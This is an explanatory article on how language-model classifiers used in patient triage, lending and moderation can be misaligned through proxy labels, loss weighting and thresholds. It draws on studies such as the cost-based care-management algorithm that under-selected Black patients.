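# Alignment problems in language-model classifiers that allocate care, credit and moderation

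## How a language model turns text into an allocation decision

A language-model classifier assigns a piece of text to a category, usually by computing a score first. Hospitals, lenders and online platforms use these scores to allocate things that are scarce or need approval, such as a nurse's attention, a loan, or permission for a post to stay online. Nobody converses with these systems, and a patient whose message waits until the afternoon because of a low score may never learn that it was scored.

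AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and rely on them want. A classifier that allocates care, credit or moderation is aligned if its high scores pick out the people whom the clinic, lender or platform means to pick out. Whether they do depends on choices people make before the system scores anyone, especially which examples the model is trained to match and how high a score must be to trigger action.

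### From a message to a score

Suppose a patient writes through her clinic's web portal that her chest feels tight and asks whether to go to the emergency room or wait. The clinic's software has to place her message in a queue that also holds refill requests and questions about appointments. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications* (Shifa, Ali and Foulger, 2025) includes a message much like this one, labeled "urgent".

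The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word is one token, while a rare drug name is split into several. The smaller version of BERT turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, then revises each list through twelve layers of computation that take all the other lists into account. By the last layer, the numbers for "tight" depend on "chest" before it and on the question about the emergency room after it. BERT uses the context on both sides of a token, whereas models such as GPT use only the context before it because they generate text one token at a time. BERT is an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers for further use and does not generate text.

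The encoder gets its abilities from pretraining, a first round of training on unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words in all, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the surrounding words. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged, so that the model would not come to depend on a marker that never appears in real use. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes ModernBERT, an updated encoder trained on two trillion tokens with 30% hidden. Filling in blanks teaches a model whatever helps it guess words, including grammar and many medical associations, but the task does not involve judging urgency.

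The subject matter of the pretraining text greatly affects how well a model predicts hidden tokens. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2020), in *ClinicalBERT*, continued BERT's fill-in exercise on notes from the intensive care unit of a Boston hospital. Their model recovered 86% of the hidden tokens in such notes, compared with 50% for the original BERT.

To classify a whole message, the system needs one list of numbers for the message, called the embedding or representation, not one per token. BERT uses the list for a special marker at the start of every input; other systems average the lists of all the tokens. A classification layer then multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, the score is p = σ(W·h), where h is the embedding, W the weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0.5 gives a score of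 about 0.62.

Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights so that messages labelled "urgent" score near 1 and the rest near 0. The penalty for a message with score p is −log p if it is labelled urgent and −log(1 − p) if it is not. The score therefore estimates how likely a message is to carry the label, and people obtain labels in different ways. Physicians at an Illinois health system labelled 280 messages by hand for Shifa and colleagues. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) mostly inferred urgency from clinicians' replies, so a message counted as most urgent if the reply sent the patient to the emergency department.

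Long documents need another step because the original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and a hospital stay can produce hundreds of notes. Huang and colleagues split the notes into n pieces, scored each piece for the risk that the patient would return to hospital within 30 days, and combined the scores as (Pmax + Pmean·n/c)/(1 + n/c), where Pmax is the highest score, Pmean is the mean score and c is a constant. Including the maximum keeps routine passages from diluting an alarming one. Including the mean, which gets more weight as n grows, limits the effect of a single unusually high score. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, which reduces the need to split documents.

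### Fine-tuning or frozen embeddings

Developers can use the labelled examples to fine-tune the whole model, which changes every weight in the encoder and the new classification layer, about 110 million in the smaller BERT. The embedding then shifts towards whatever predicts the labels. Developers can instead freeze the encoder, compute each text's embedding once, and train only a small classifier on the embeddings. *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026) wrote patients' records out as text, ran them through frozen models, averaged the final layer, and predicted epilepsy from the result.

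Freezing the encoder saves compute, and one set of embeddings can serve many classifiers. But the small classifier can only use distinctions that pretraining happened to preserve, and the resulting loss in performance varies widely between tasks. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier on frozen embeddings scored 69.9 on a benchmark of positive and negative film-review phrases, against 86.1 for full fine-tuning. On news topics the scores were closer, at 84.1 and 88.2. A more elaborate classifier on the same frozen encoder beat plain fine-tuning on most of the datasets. Fine-tuning can also be erratic. Its results on a question-sorting task had a standard deviation of 12 points, and Devlin and colleagues had already found the larger BERT unstable on small datasets.

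Frozen embeddings "do not establish the behaviour of a fine-tuned model", according to *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical guide to research methods. A bias in a frozen embedding may grow or shrink when fine-tuning changes the encoder.

### What "non-generative" covers

Warner and colleagues use "nongenerative" for applications such as search and classification, which produce a ranking or a category instead of new prose. The term describes the task better than the underlying model. The epilepsy researchers, for example, used versions of LLaMA and Qwen, two families of text generators, that other developers had adapted to output embeddings. The term still fits such a system from the patient's point of view, because the patient is affected by the resulting ranking or category.

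A generative model that returns only a label is the borderline case. Shifa and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a message was medically urgent. Gatto and colleagues showed a model two messages, asked whether the second should get attention before the first, and used the probability it assigned to "YES" as a score. Comparing every pair in an inbox and ranking messages by their number of wins produces a queue. These models generate a word, but they do the same job as an encoder with a classification layer, and if their labels are poor stand-ins for urgency, they will misplace patients in the same way. Depending on the system, the clinic may receive a score or only a "Yes" or "No".

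### Thresholds and errors

A score does nothing by itself. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for example by moving a message to the top of a nurse's list. Take an invented clinic that receives 1,000 messages, of which 80 are urgent. That share is realistic: Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, found hazards in 8.2% of 2,000 real messages from Medicaid patients. At some threshold the clinic's classifier produces these results:

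| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Not urgent | 276 | 644 | 920 |
| Total | 344 | 656 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the system flags, here 68 of 80, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged, here 644 of 920, or 0.70. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 68 of 344, or about 20%. Precision is low because urgent messages are rare, so the 276 false alarms far outnumber the 68 correct flags even though the system flags only 30% of non-urgent messages. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the classifier gets 71% of the messages right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 92% right.

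These figures all change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not, because it depends only on how the scores rank the messages. Pairing each of the 80 urgent messages with each of the 920 others gives 73,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the urgent message has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give about 0.5. Computing the AUC requires scores that rank the messages, so Basu and colleagues could not compute it for the prompted generative models in their study, which returned only a flag.

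Calibration, a separate property, is how closely scores match actual frequencies. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 messages that score 0.2 will be urgent. Halving every score would make the classifier poorly calibrated without changing the AUC.

Calibration matters when a clinic sets its threshold by weighing one kind of error against the other. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, did this for Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider that wanted to find messages from patients in crisis. After surveying clinicians, managers and data scientists, the team counted one missed crisis as equal to 20 false alarms. If p is the probability that a message comes from a patient in crisis, flagging it makes sense when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 0.048). Applying that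 threshold to the model's scores is correct only if the scores are true probabilities. The team instead searched for the threshold that gave the lowest weighted total of errors on its own data, and the deployed system used 0.01.

### When capacity sets the threshold

A threshold based on a 20-to-1 ratio is workable only if someone has time for the false alarms. Suppose a nurse in the invented clinic needs three minutes for each flagged message. The 344 flagged messages would take a little over 17 hours. If the clinic can spare only ten nurse-hours, the nurses can handle 200 messages, so the threshold has to rise to the 200th-highest score, regardless of how bad anyone thinks each kind of error is.

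Suppose that those 200 messages include 52 of the urgent ones. Sensitivity falls to 0.65 and the number of missed urgent messages rises from 12 to 28, even though precision rises to 26% and the model is the same. On a day with 1,500 messages, the same ten hours would cover 13% of the inbox instead of 20%, so a message with the same score might get a prompt reply on Monday but wait in the ordinary queue on Tuesday. When the number of places is fixed, only the order of the scores affects who gets one, not their calibration. Any systematic error in that order, such as lower scores for patients who describe their symptoms in unusual words, therefore affects who gets the nurse's time.

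Huang and colleagues built a version of this constraint into their evaluation of ClinicalBERT. Hospital staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore alarms altogether, a problem clinicians call alarm fatigue. The researchers therefore fixed the precision in advance and compared models by the sensitivity each reached at that level.

### Where such classifiers are in use

Patient messages are the clearest case, because there are now more of them than staff can keep up with. Portal messages to physicians rose by 157% with the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, and even where a team shares an inbox, someone still has to judge how urgent each message is. Cerebral's system for flagging crisis messages, running by October 2022, is a useful precedent, though it combines a list of crisis phrases with a simple statistical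 model of word frequencies and is not a language model in the present sense. In a month of live traffic it caught 97.5% of crisis messages with a precision of 66%. A crisis specialist typically dealt with a message within 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. This compares a median with an average and has no control group, but a change that large is unlikely to be an artefact. Staff also kept reviewing the messages that the system did not flag, so a crisis message it missed was delayed rather than left unread.

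At Johns Hopkins Medicine, Santamaria-Pang, Tuan and colleagues (*OPTIC*, 2025) trained BERT, an encoder, to separate clinical messages from administrative ones. They deployed it for testing by practising clinicians through Epic, the company whose software holds the hospital's records. Its 89% accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4, which supplied the labels and had itself matched physicians' judgement on 99% of about 2,000 messages. Swaminathan and colleagues observe that health systems rarely deploy the models that researchers publish. For example, Ren, Wu and colleagues (*Automatic uncovering of patient primary concerns in portal messages*, 2024) found that nine BERT-type models all beat older methods at sorting 2,239 Mayo Clinic messages by the patient's main concern, but this was a research exercise.

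ClinicalBERT was an early demonstration of the approach on archived hospital notes, and NYUTron, which NYU Langone Health presented in 2023, brought it much closer to use in patient care. Moderation has the longest public history. Google's Perspective API has scored online comments for toxicity since 2017, and developers now also use encoders to catch toxic prompts before a chatbot answers them. In lending, the closest equivalents are models that take a customer's sequence of account transactions as input instead of text.

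### Why encoders are still chosen

Small encoders are still used despite the improvement in generative models, and the most obvious reason is cost. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues had a GPT-4 prompt that outperformed their BERT model, but they chose BERT because Johns Hopkins handles over a million messages a year. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) reported that sorting a million news items by topic cost between $6 and $10 with fine-tuned encoders and between $276 and $1,272 with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

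The encoders were usually faster than the generative models. On short phrases, the encoders typically answered in 98 to 147 milliseconds and the generative models in 326 to 1,394. On long film reviews, however, GPT-4o was faster than two of the three encoders, which ran on modest hardware.

Neither encoders nor generative models are consistently more accurate. In Valdes Gonzalez's tests, the best encoder had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) on news topics, 94.6 to 91.4, but a lower one on film reviews, 94.8 to 96.5. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because its encoders and generators were built as matched pairs. On a standard classification task, the encoders typically beat even generators of the next size up. Other results depend more on the labelled examples than on the type of model. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), systems that compared a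 text's embedding with those of labelled examples scored 5.6 points higher than generative models that had no examples. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.81 on message urgency, against 0.295 for a prompted Qwen model, but the test messages were synthetic, like those the encoder was trained on.

Generative models can overtake encoders when they are fine-tuned too. Shifa and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 97.5% accuracy on urgency, while fine-tuned ClinicalBERT reached 79%, barely above the 76% of a simple word-frequency model. The study used only 280 messages from one health system, so the gap may reflect how little data a large model needs more than how encoders perform in general. Several of the generative models in these comparisons also have stronger successors, so a claim that encoders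 are more accurate would be hard to defend for long.

An encoder's more durable advantage is that it gives a probability for every category. A clinic can recalibrate these probabilities and apply whatever threshold its staffing allows. Valdes Gonzalez points out that commercial generative models often return only the label, or a substitute for a probability that cannot be compared across versions. An organisation can also run an encoder on its own machines, which helps with privacy, and keep the same version for years, which lets an auditor reproduce an old decision.

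## What it means for a classifier to be misaligned

A classifier is misaligned when its training succeeded but its scores and the rule for acting on them together fail to serve the decision-maker's purpose. Training succeeds if the model predicts its labels about as well as the data allow, on new cases as well as old ones. For example, an encoder with stable, well-calibrated scores can still put the wrong patients at the front of the queue.

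Under this definition, a classifier can be misaligned without having plans or holding a conversation, though some researchers reserve the word "misaligned" for agents. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Unlike a human agent, who has interests of their own, an AI system has only the objective its developers programmed. LaCroix attributes misalignment to a difference between that objective and what the principal wanted, or to the principal's inability to see well enough what the system is doing.

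Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a misaligned system as one that "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. The word "knowingly" makes the definition sound narrower than it is, because the paper counts a system as knowing about any factor present in the system or its training process. Its first example is decision-support software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups.

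They also treat misalignment as a property of the model alone, which is too narrow for allocation because the same scores can serve a clinic well at one threshold and badly at another. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) points out that once a system selects actions, alignment can fail even when the predictions are well calibrated.

### From purpose to action

Something can go wrong at every step as a developer moves from a purpose to a target, then to a proxy label, a loss function, a learned model, a threshold and finally an action.

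Suppose the clinic's purpose is to keep any patient from being harmed by waiting. Someone has to turn that purpose into a target, which is a fact about each message, such as how soon the patient needs care. Many purposes have several parts, and a single target may leave some out. Staff at a child-welfare hotline, for example, worry about both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, warn that a model that predicts only one of these may do worse in practice than its test results suggest.

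The target also has to refer to a particular decision. The clinic needs to know what would happen to a patient whose message waited, but its records show what happened after staff responded. In the data, a patient who recovered because a nurse called within minutes looks like someone who was never at risk. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) call this problem decision dependency. Under suitable conditions, developers can fix it by training only on records of people who received the decision the target refers to.

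Zhang and Coston asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to write code for predicting outcomes from tables of records, and checked whether the code dealt with decision dependency. Without a hint, the six earlier models never dealt with it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer models did in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare ones. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, nearly all the code was correct. The models can evidently do the statistics, but they will often choose the wrong target if an analyst leaves the choice to them.

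The target seldom appears in the records, so developers train on a proxy label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of hospital readmission as a proxy for quality of care, and *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee. The loss function determines how heavily each kind of error counts during training, and it may weight a missed emergency and a false alarm equally even though the clinic considers one worse than the other.

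A good label and a suitable loss function do not determine which model training produces. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that survival will not improve as the cancer's stage advances, other things being equal. Two models trained on the same data violated this expectation in different ways. When the researchers surveyed clinicians and built the clinicians' expectations into the training, performance did not suffer. The data were compatible with both sensible and odd models, and test scores would not have shown which kind a model was. These models used tables of patient characteristics, but the same problem can arise with other kinds of data.

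A clinic can get poor results from a good model if it uses a threshold chosen for last year's staffing, or if the action it takes on the model's output does not help. For example, flagging a message is useless if the flag goes to a nurse who isn't authorized to book an appointment.

### Setting a threshold from unequal costs

Cerebral's 20-to-1 ratio is one instance of a general rule. If a missed case carries a loss of M, a false alarm carries a loss of F and correct decisions carry no loss, acting gives the lower loss on average when the probability that the case is real exceeds F/(F + M). Elkan (2001) set out the theory behind such rules in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

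The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, has a credit example in which approving a bad borrower costs five times as much as refusing a good one. The threshold for refusal is then 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants and perfectly calibrated scores:

| Applicants | Predicted chance of default | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
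| 600 | 5% | 30 | 570 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 | 225 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses only the last group. It turns away 40 good borrowers, which costs 40 units, and approves 105 bad ones, which costs 525, for a total of 565. At a threshold of 0.17, it also refuses the middle group, turning away 265 good borrowers and approving 30 bad ones. The total cost falls to 415, even though wrong decisions roughly double, from 145 to 295. A lender that chose its threshold for accuracy would have picked 0.5 and lost 150 units more.

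### External and internal alignment

The invented lender trained an ordinary model and brought in the costs afterwards. Many developers instead change the training itself, by making the loss larger for the kind of case they most want to catch. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "aligned learning premise" behind this approach failed in both applications tested. The premise, which seems obvious, is that a model will serve people better if its training reflects what they care about.

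Their framework splits a system d(x) = δ(f(x)) into a model f, which turns an input x into probabilities, and a decision rule δ, which turns those probabilities into an action. The human's preferences are a function u(a, y), the value of taking action a when the truth is y. External alignment holds if the chosen loss function yields a model that, combined with a decision rule, maximises the expected value of u. Internal alignment holds if training on a loss function yields the model that minimises that loss. A misaligned classifier, as defined above, fails at external alignment. An internal failure is one possible cause, and it is easy to overlook because the loss still falls during training and developers can't see that another method would have lowered it further.

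Training on a loss function can give a worse result by that same loss function. Suppose a hospital considers a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm and weights the loss accordingly. If a patient's true probability of pneumonia is q, the output that minimises the weighted loss is 99q/(99q + 1 − q) rather than q. The best output is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% chance and 0.99 for one with a 50% chance. These inflated outputs are right for deciding whom to treat, but they are so close together that failing to distinguish the two patients adds little to the model's loss.

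In a group where half the patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and half have a 50% chance, learning to tell the two halves apart lowers the ordinary loss by about 17% but the weighted loss by only about 11%. Autor and colleagues conclude that weighting gives the right incentive for choosing an output but too weak an incentive for learning. The effect reverses at extreme probabilities, so weighting could still help where the initial learning is very easy.

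They tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single diagnosis or none, and on two standard collections of everyday images. In most of the tests they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. One set of models trained on the weighted loss. The other trained on the ordinary loss, and the researchers applied the weights to its outputs afterwards, using the formula above extended to many classes. These are averages over five training runs:

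| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
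| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training every time, and for every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. In the external comparison, which uses utility instead of weighted loss, it made only small gains for four classes and tied for two. Adjusting the outputs after training is essential, since for pneumonia the ordinary model's raw outputs did worse than weighted training.

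The paper's title overstates the lesson for text classifiers. The models sorted images into many classes, while most triage and lending systems make a yes-or-no prediction. Three of the four authors had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no problem and found only small effects. Elkan also argued that changing the balance of training examples makes little difference to standard two-class methods. For a clinic's inbox, keeping costs out of training may therefore improve accuracy only negligibly. It is still useful because the clinic can then account for costs by changing a threshold, without retraining the model. With two classes, leaving the scores unweighted and acting above 0.01 gives the same decisions as weighting them 99 to 1 and acting above 0.5.

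### Error, unfairness, misuse and bad purposes

A classifier can produce bad outcomes without being misaligned. The invented clinic's classifier missed 12 of 80 urgent messages. If those 12 patients wrote nothing that hinted at their condition, no classifier could have found them from the text, and the misses are ordinary error. The misses are more than ordinary error if the patients described their symptoms in a dialect that the labelling physicians tended to misread. More labels from the same physicians would then only teach the model to reproduce their misreading more exactly. Shah and colleagues similarly call it a mistake, rather than misalignment, when an AI system jokes about death with a user because nobody told it the user was at a funeral, since the cause lies outside the system and its training.

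Unfairness overlaps with misalignment, but either can occur alone. A classifier may do exactly what a lender that cares only about profit wants, and still refuse almost everyone in a poor district. A classifier that predicts a useless label is misaligned, but it may fail every group equally. Coston and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge whether a model is fair before establishing what it predicts, which is a good reason to ask about alignment first.

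Misuse occurs when someone uses a working system against its developer's intent, as when a government searches for dissidents with a classifier built to find violent threats. Better alignment does not prevent this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument is about future general AI, but a more accurate classifier is also more useful to whoever takes it over.

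Finally, the purpose itself may be objectionable. If an insurer wants to avoid paying valid claims and builds a classifier to find the customers least likely to appeal, the classifier may be perfectly aligned with the insurer's purpose. Retraining it would not correct that purpose, so the remedy lies with regulators and courts.

### Two test cases

A hospital's billing office might use a model to decide which claims need more supporting documents. The model predicts very accurately whether an insurer will deny a claim. That is what the office wants to know, so the model is aligned even if many of the denials are unjustified.

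Now suppose an insurer uses the same model to decide which claims to deny, with the aim of paying for medically necessary care. Past denials are now a proxy for lack of medical necessity, and the model reproduces unjustified denials along with justified ones. Its accuracy doesn't justify this use because, as Zhang and Coston observe, a model can predict recorded outcomes accurately and still estimate the wrong quantity for its intended use.

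Decision dependency can also cause the hospital's version to become misaligned. Once the office adds documents to risky claims, the insurer pays more of them. A model retrained on those records will rate such claims as safe, and the office will stop adding the documents that got them paid.

The second case is a model that predicts what each patient will cost. A payer that wants to cut spending buys it to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Cost looks like the payer's target, so the model's scores seem to be aligned. The same scores would be misaligned for a clinic that wanted to help the sickest patients, because the clinic would be using cost as a proxy for need.

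I would be too quick, however, to call the model aligned even for the payer.

The payer wants to lower costs, but the programme cannot always reduce the costs of the most expensive patients. Someone awaiting a transplant will be expensive whatever a care manager does, while someone with poorly controlled diabetes might avoid a hospital stay with a care manager's help. A payer that enrols patients by predicted cost alone may therefore spend its money on the wrong people by its own standard.

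### Whose purpose counts

The payer and the clinic disagree about the same scores because they want different things. LaCroix considers this normal, and thinks the useful question about a system is "whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He divides the possible principals into shareholders, who build, deploy, use or profit from a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. The groups can overlap, but he expects the most consequential misalignment where they don't overlap.

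Other researchers give different answers about whose intentions or values matter. Shah and colleagues refer to the developer's intent, and Coston and colleagues to the collective values of the relevant stakeholders and communities. Autor and colleagues allow the engineer's preferences to reflect those of the doctors, the hospital or the software company, but they do not list the patient whose X-ray is being classified.

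The choice affects who gets a loan. In the lending example, refusing a good borrower cost one unit, the lender's lost profit. If the applicant's own loss counts as one more unit, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7, or about 0.29, with no change to the model or its scores. All 300 people in the middle group then get their loans, including the 225 who would repay.

A large advantage of taking the decision-maker's purpose as the standard is that an outsider can check a system against it. If the standard were everyone's interests at once, almost any system that allocates something scarce would be misaligned for somebody, and the word would barely distinguish one system from another. The disadvantage is that "aligned" can sound like praise for a system that serves its owner and harms other people. It helps to name the principal each time and to hold organisations to the purposes they announce.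 If the payer tells patients that its programme is for the sickest, the cost predictor fails that purpose, whatever the payer privately wants.

### The objection from measurement validity

Social scientists may see "misalignment" as a new name for invalidity. They have long distinguished a construct, such as intelligence or need, from the quantity used to measure it, and they call a measure valid if it captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms that researchers blame on unfair algorithms come directly from mismatches between the two, such as the use of care costs to measure care needs. If misalignment is just invalidity, the new name may lead computer scientists to ignore methods that already exist.

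Validity covers more than accurate measurement, which makes the objection harder to answer. Jacobs and Wallach include "consequential validity", which concerns what happens when people use a measurement. A designer may measure someone's standing height accurately and still build a kitchen counter that the person cannot reach from a wheelchair. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) covers much of the rest of the chain by examining how measurement error, selection bias and the effects of intervention combine to undermine a prediction target.

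The objection is largely right for proxy labels. To check whether a label captures need, a developer should use the established tests, such as comparing it with other measures of need. Coston and colleagues use the term "target misalignment" for a problem they classify as construct invalidity.

The decision rule is harder to treat as a matter of validity. Two lenders can use the same valid estimate of default risk but set different thresholds, and only one of the thresholds may suit its lender's costs. Consequential validity can cover this case, but only by asking what the lender wants and whom its decisions affect, and alignment starts from those questions. Training also adds problems that a ruler or a questionnaire does not have. The X-ray experiments changed what a model learned without changing any labels, and the prostate cancer models behaved differently after training on the same outcomes.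 In both cases, a developer could validate the label thoroughly and still not know which model the training would produce.

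## Labels that stand in for what is wanted

Developers usually choose a proxy label because somebody already records it. Insurers record what each patient cost last year, and hospitals record who was readmitted within a month. They don't collect these records to measure who needs help, and a model trained on them reproduces any gap between the record and the need. Two American healthcare models show how large the gap can be: a commercial tool that predicted costs from insurance claims and read no text, and NYUTron, an encoder that reads discharge notes and predicts readmission.

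### A care programme allocated by predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use prediction software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products, Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

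The researchers could see the tool's inputs, its scores and what it was trained to predict, and they could link all of this to patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The tool took a year of each patient's claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to the patient's doctor and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

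At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Differences in how doctors record diagnoses are unlikely to explain this gap, because laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

An auditor who made the most obvious check, comparing the scores with the label, would still have found them well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

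### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

The two findings are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often received care late.

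Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomised trial the researchers cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

A hypothetical example shows how patients who have less spent on their care end up having to be sicker to get help. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for patients in group A but only $1,500 for those in group B, who get less treatment for the same illness, and that a model predicts everyone's costs perfectly.

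1. A patient in group A with three conditions costs $6,000, and so does a patient in group B with four.
2. The model gives both patients the same score. The score is correct for both, so the model is calibrated on cost in each group.
3. The clinic enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. Patients in group A therefore need three conditions to get in, and patients in group B need four.
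4. A patient in group B with three conditions costs $4,500 and stays out, despite being as sick as a patient in group A who got in.

Let R be the score, C the cost and H the patient's health needs, and let E stand for the average. A model is calibrated on cost across groups A and B if E[C | R, A] = E[C | R, B], and calibrated on need if E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B]. If the same needs produce lower costs in group B than in group A, a model calibrated on cost will generally not be calibrated on need.

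The invented model makes no errors, so a larger model or more data could not improve it. In the real tool, leaving out race did not prevent the bias, because a patient's past costs already reflect unequal access to care. Any model trained to predict costs would have the same problem, including an encoder that uses clinical notes, which might also reveal the patient's race. The size of the gap would depend on the hospital, so the figure of one extra chronic condition does not apply generally.

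### What changed with the label

To estimate the size of the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that treated equally sick patients equally. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not run this procedure because it requires data on patients' actual health during the year being predicted.

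The researchers then tried something a hospital could do. They trained three new models on the same records, in the same way and without race, but with different labels. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of test patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

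| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, while the other columns change much less. The model trained on chronic conditions found almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs. A developer using the usual measures of accuracy might have considered all three labels acceptable and picked the most convenient one.

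Even the chronic-conditions label is imperfect, because it counts only conditions that somebody has diagnosed and recorded, and a person who never sees a doctor has none. If Black patients are more likely to go undiagnosed, 26.7% is still too low.

### What doctors did with the scores

Most enrolment decisions depended on how doctors responded to the scores, so doctors had a chance to correct them, but they corrected very little. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked the same number at random from each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues interpret the difference as a small correction by doctors, but by their test it could easily be chance (P = 0.83).

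Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Ignoring the cost scores and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it to 29.2%.

The doctors also did not pick out sicker patients in general. The people they enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, about the same as the 3.4% expected from random choice within bands. Choosing by predicted health within bands would have raised this to 6.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who may have known which patients would take part and had to follow administrative rules that the simulation left out. Still, their choices did little to correct for the label.

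### Was cost a reasonable label?

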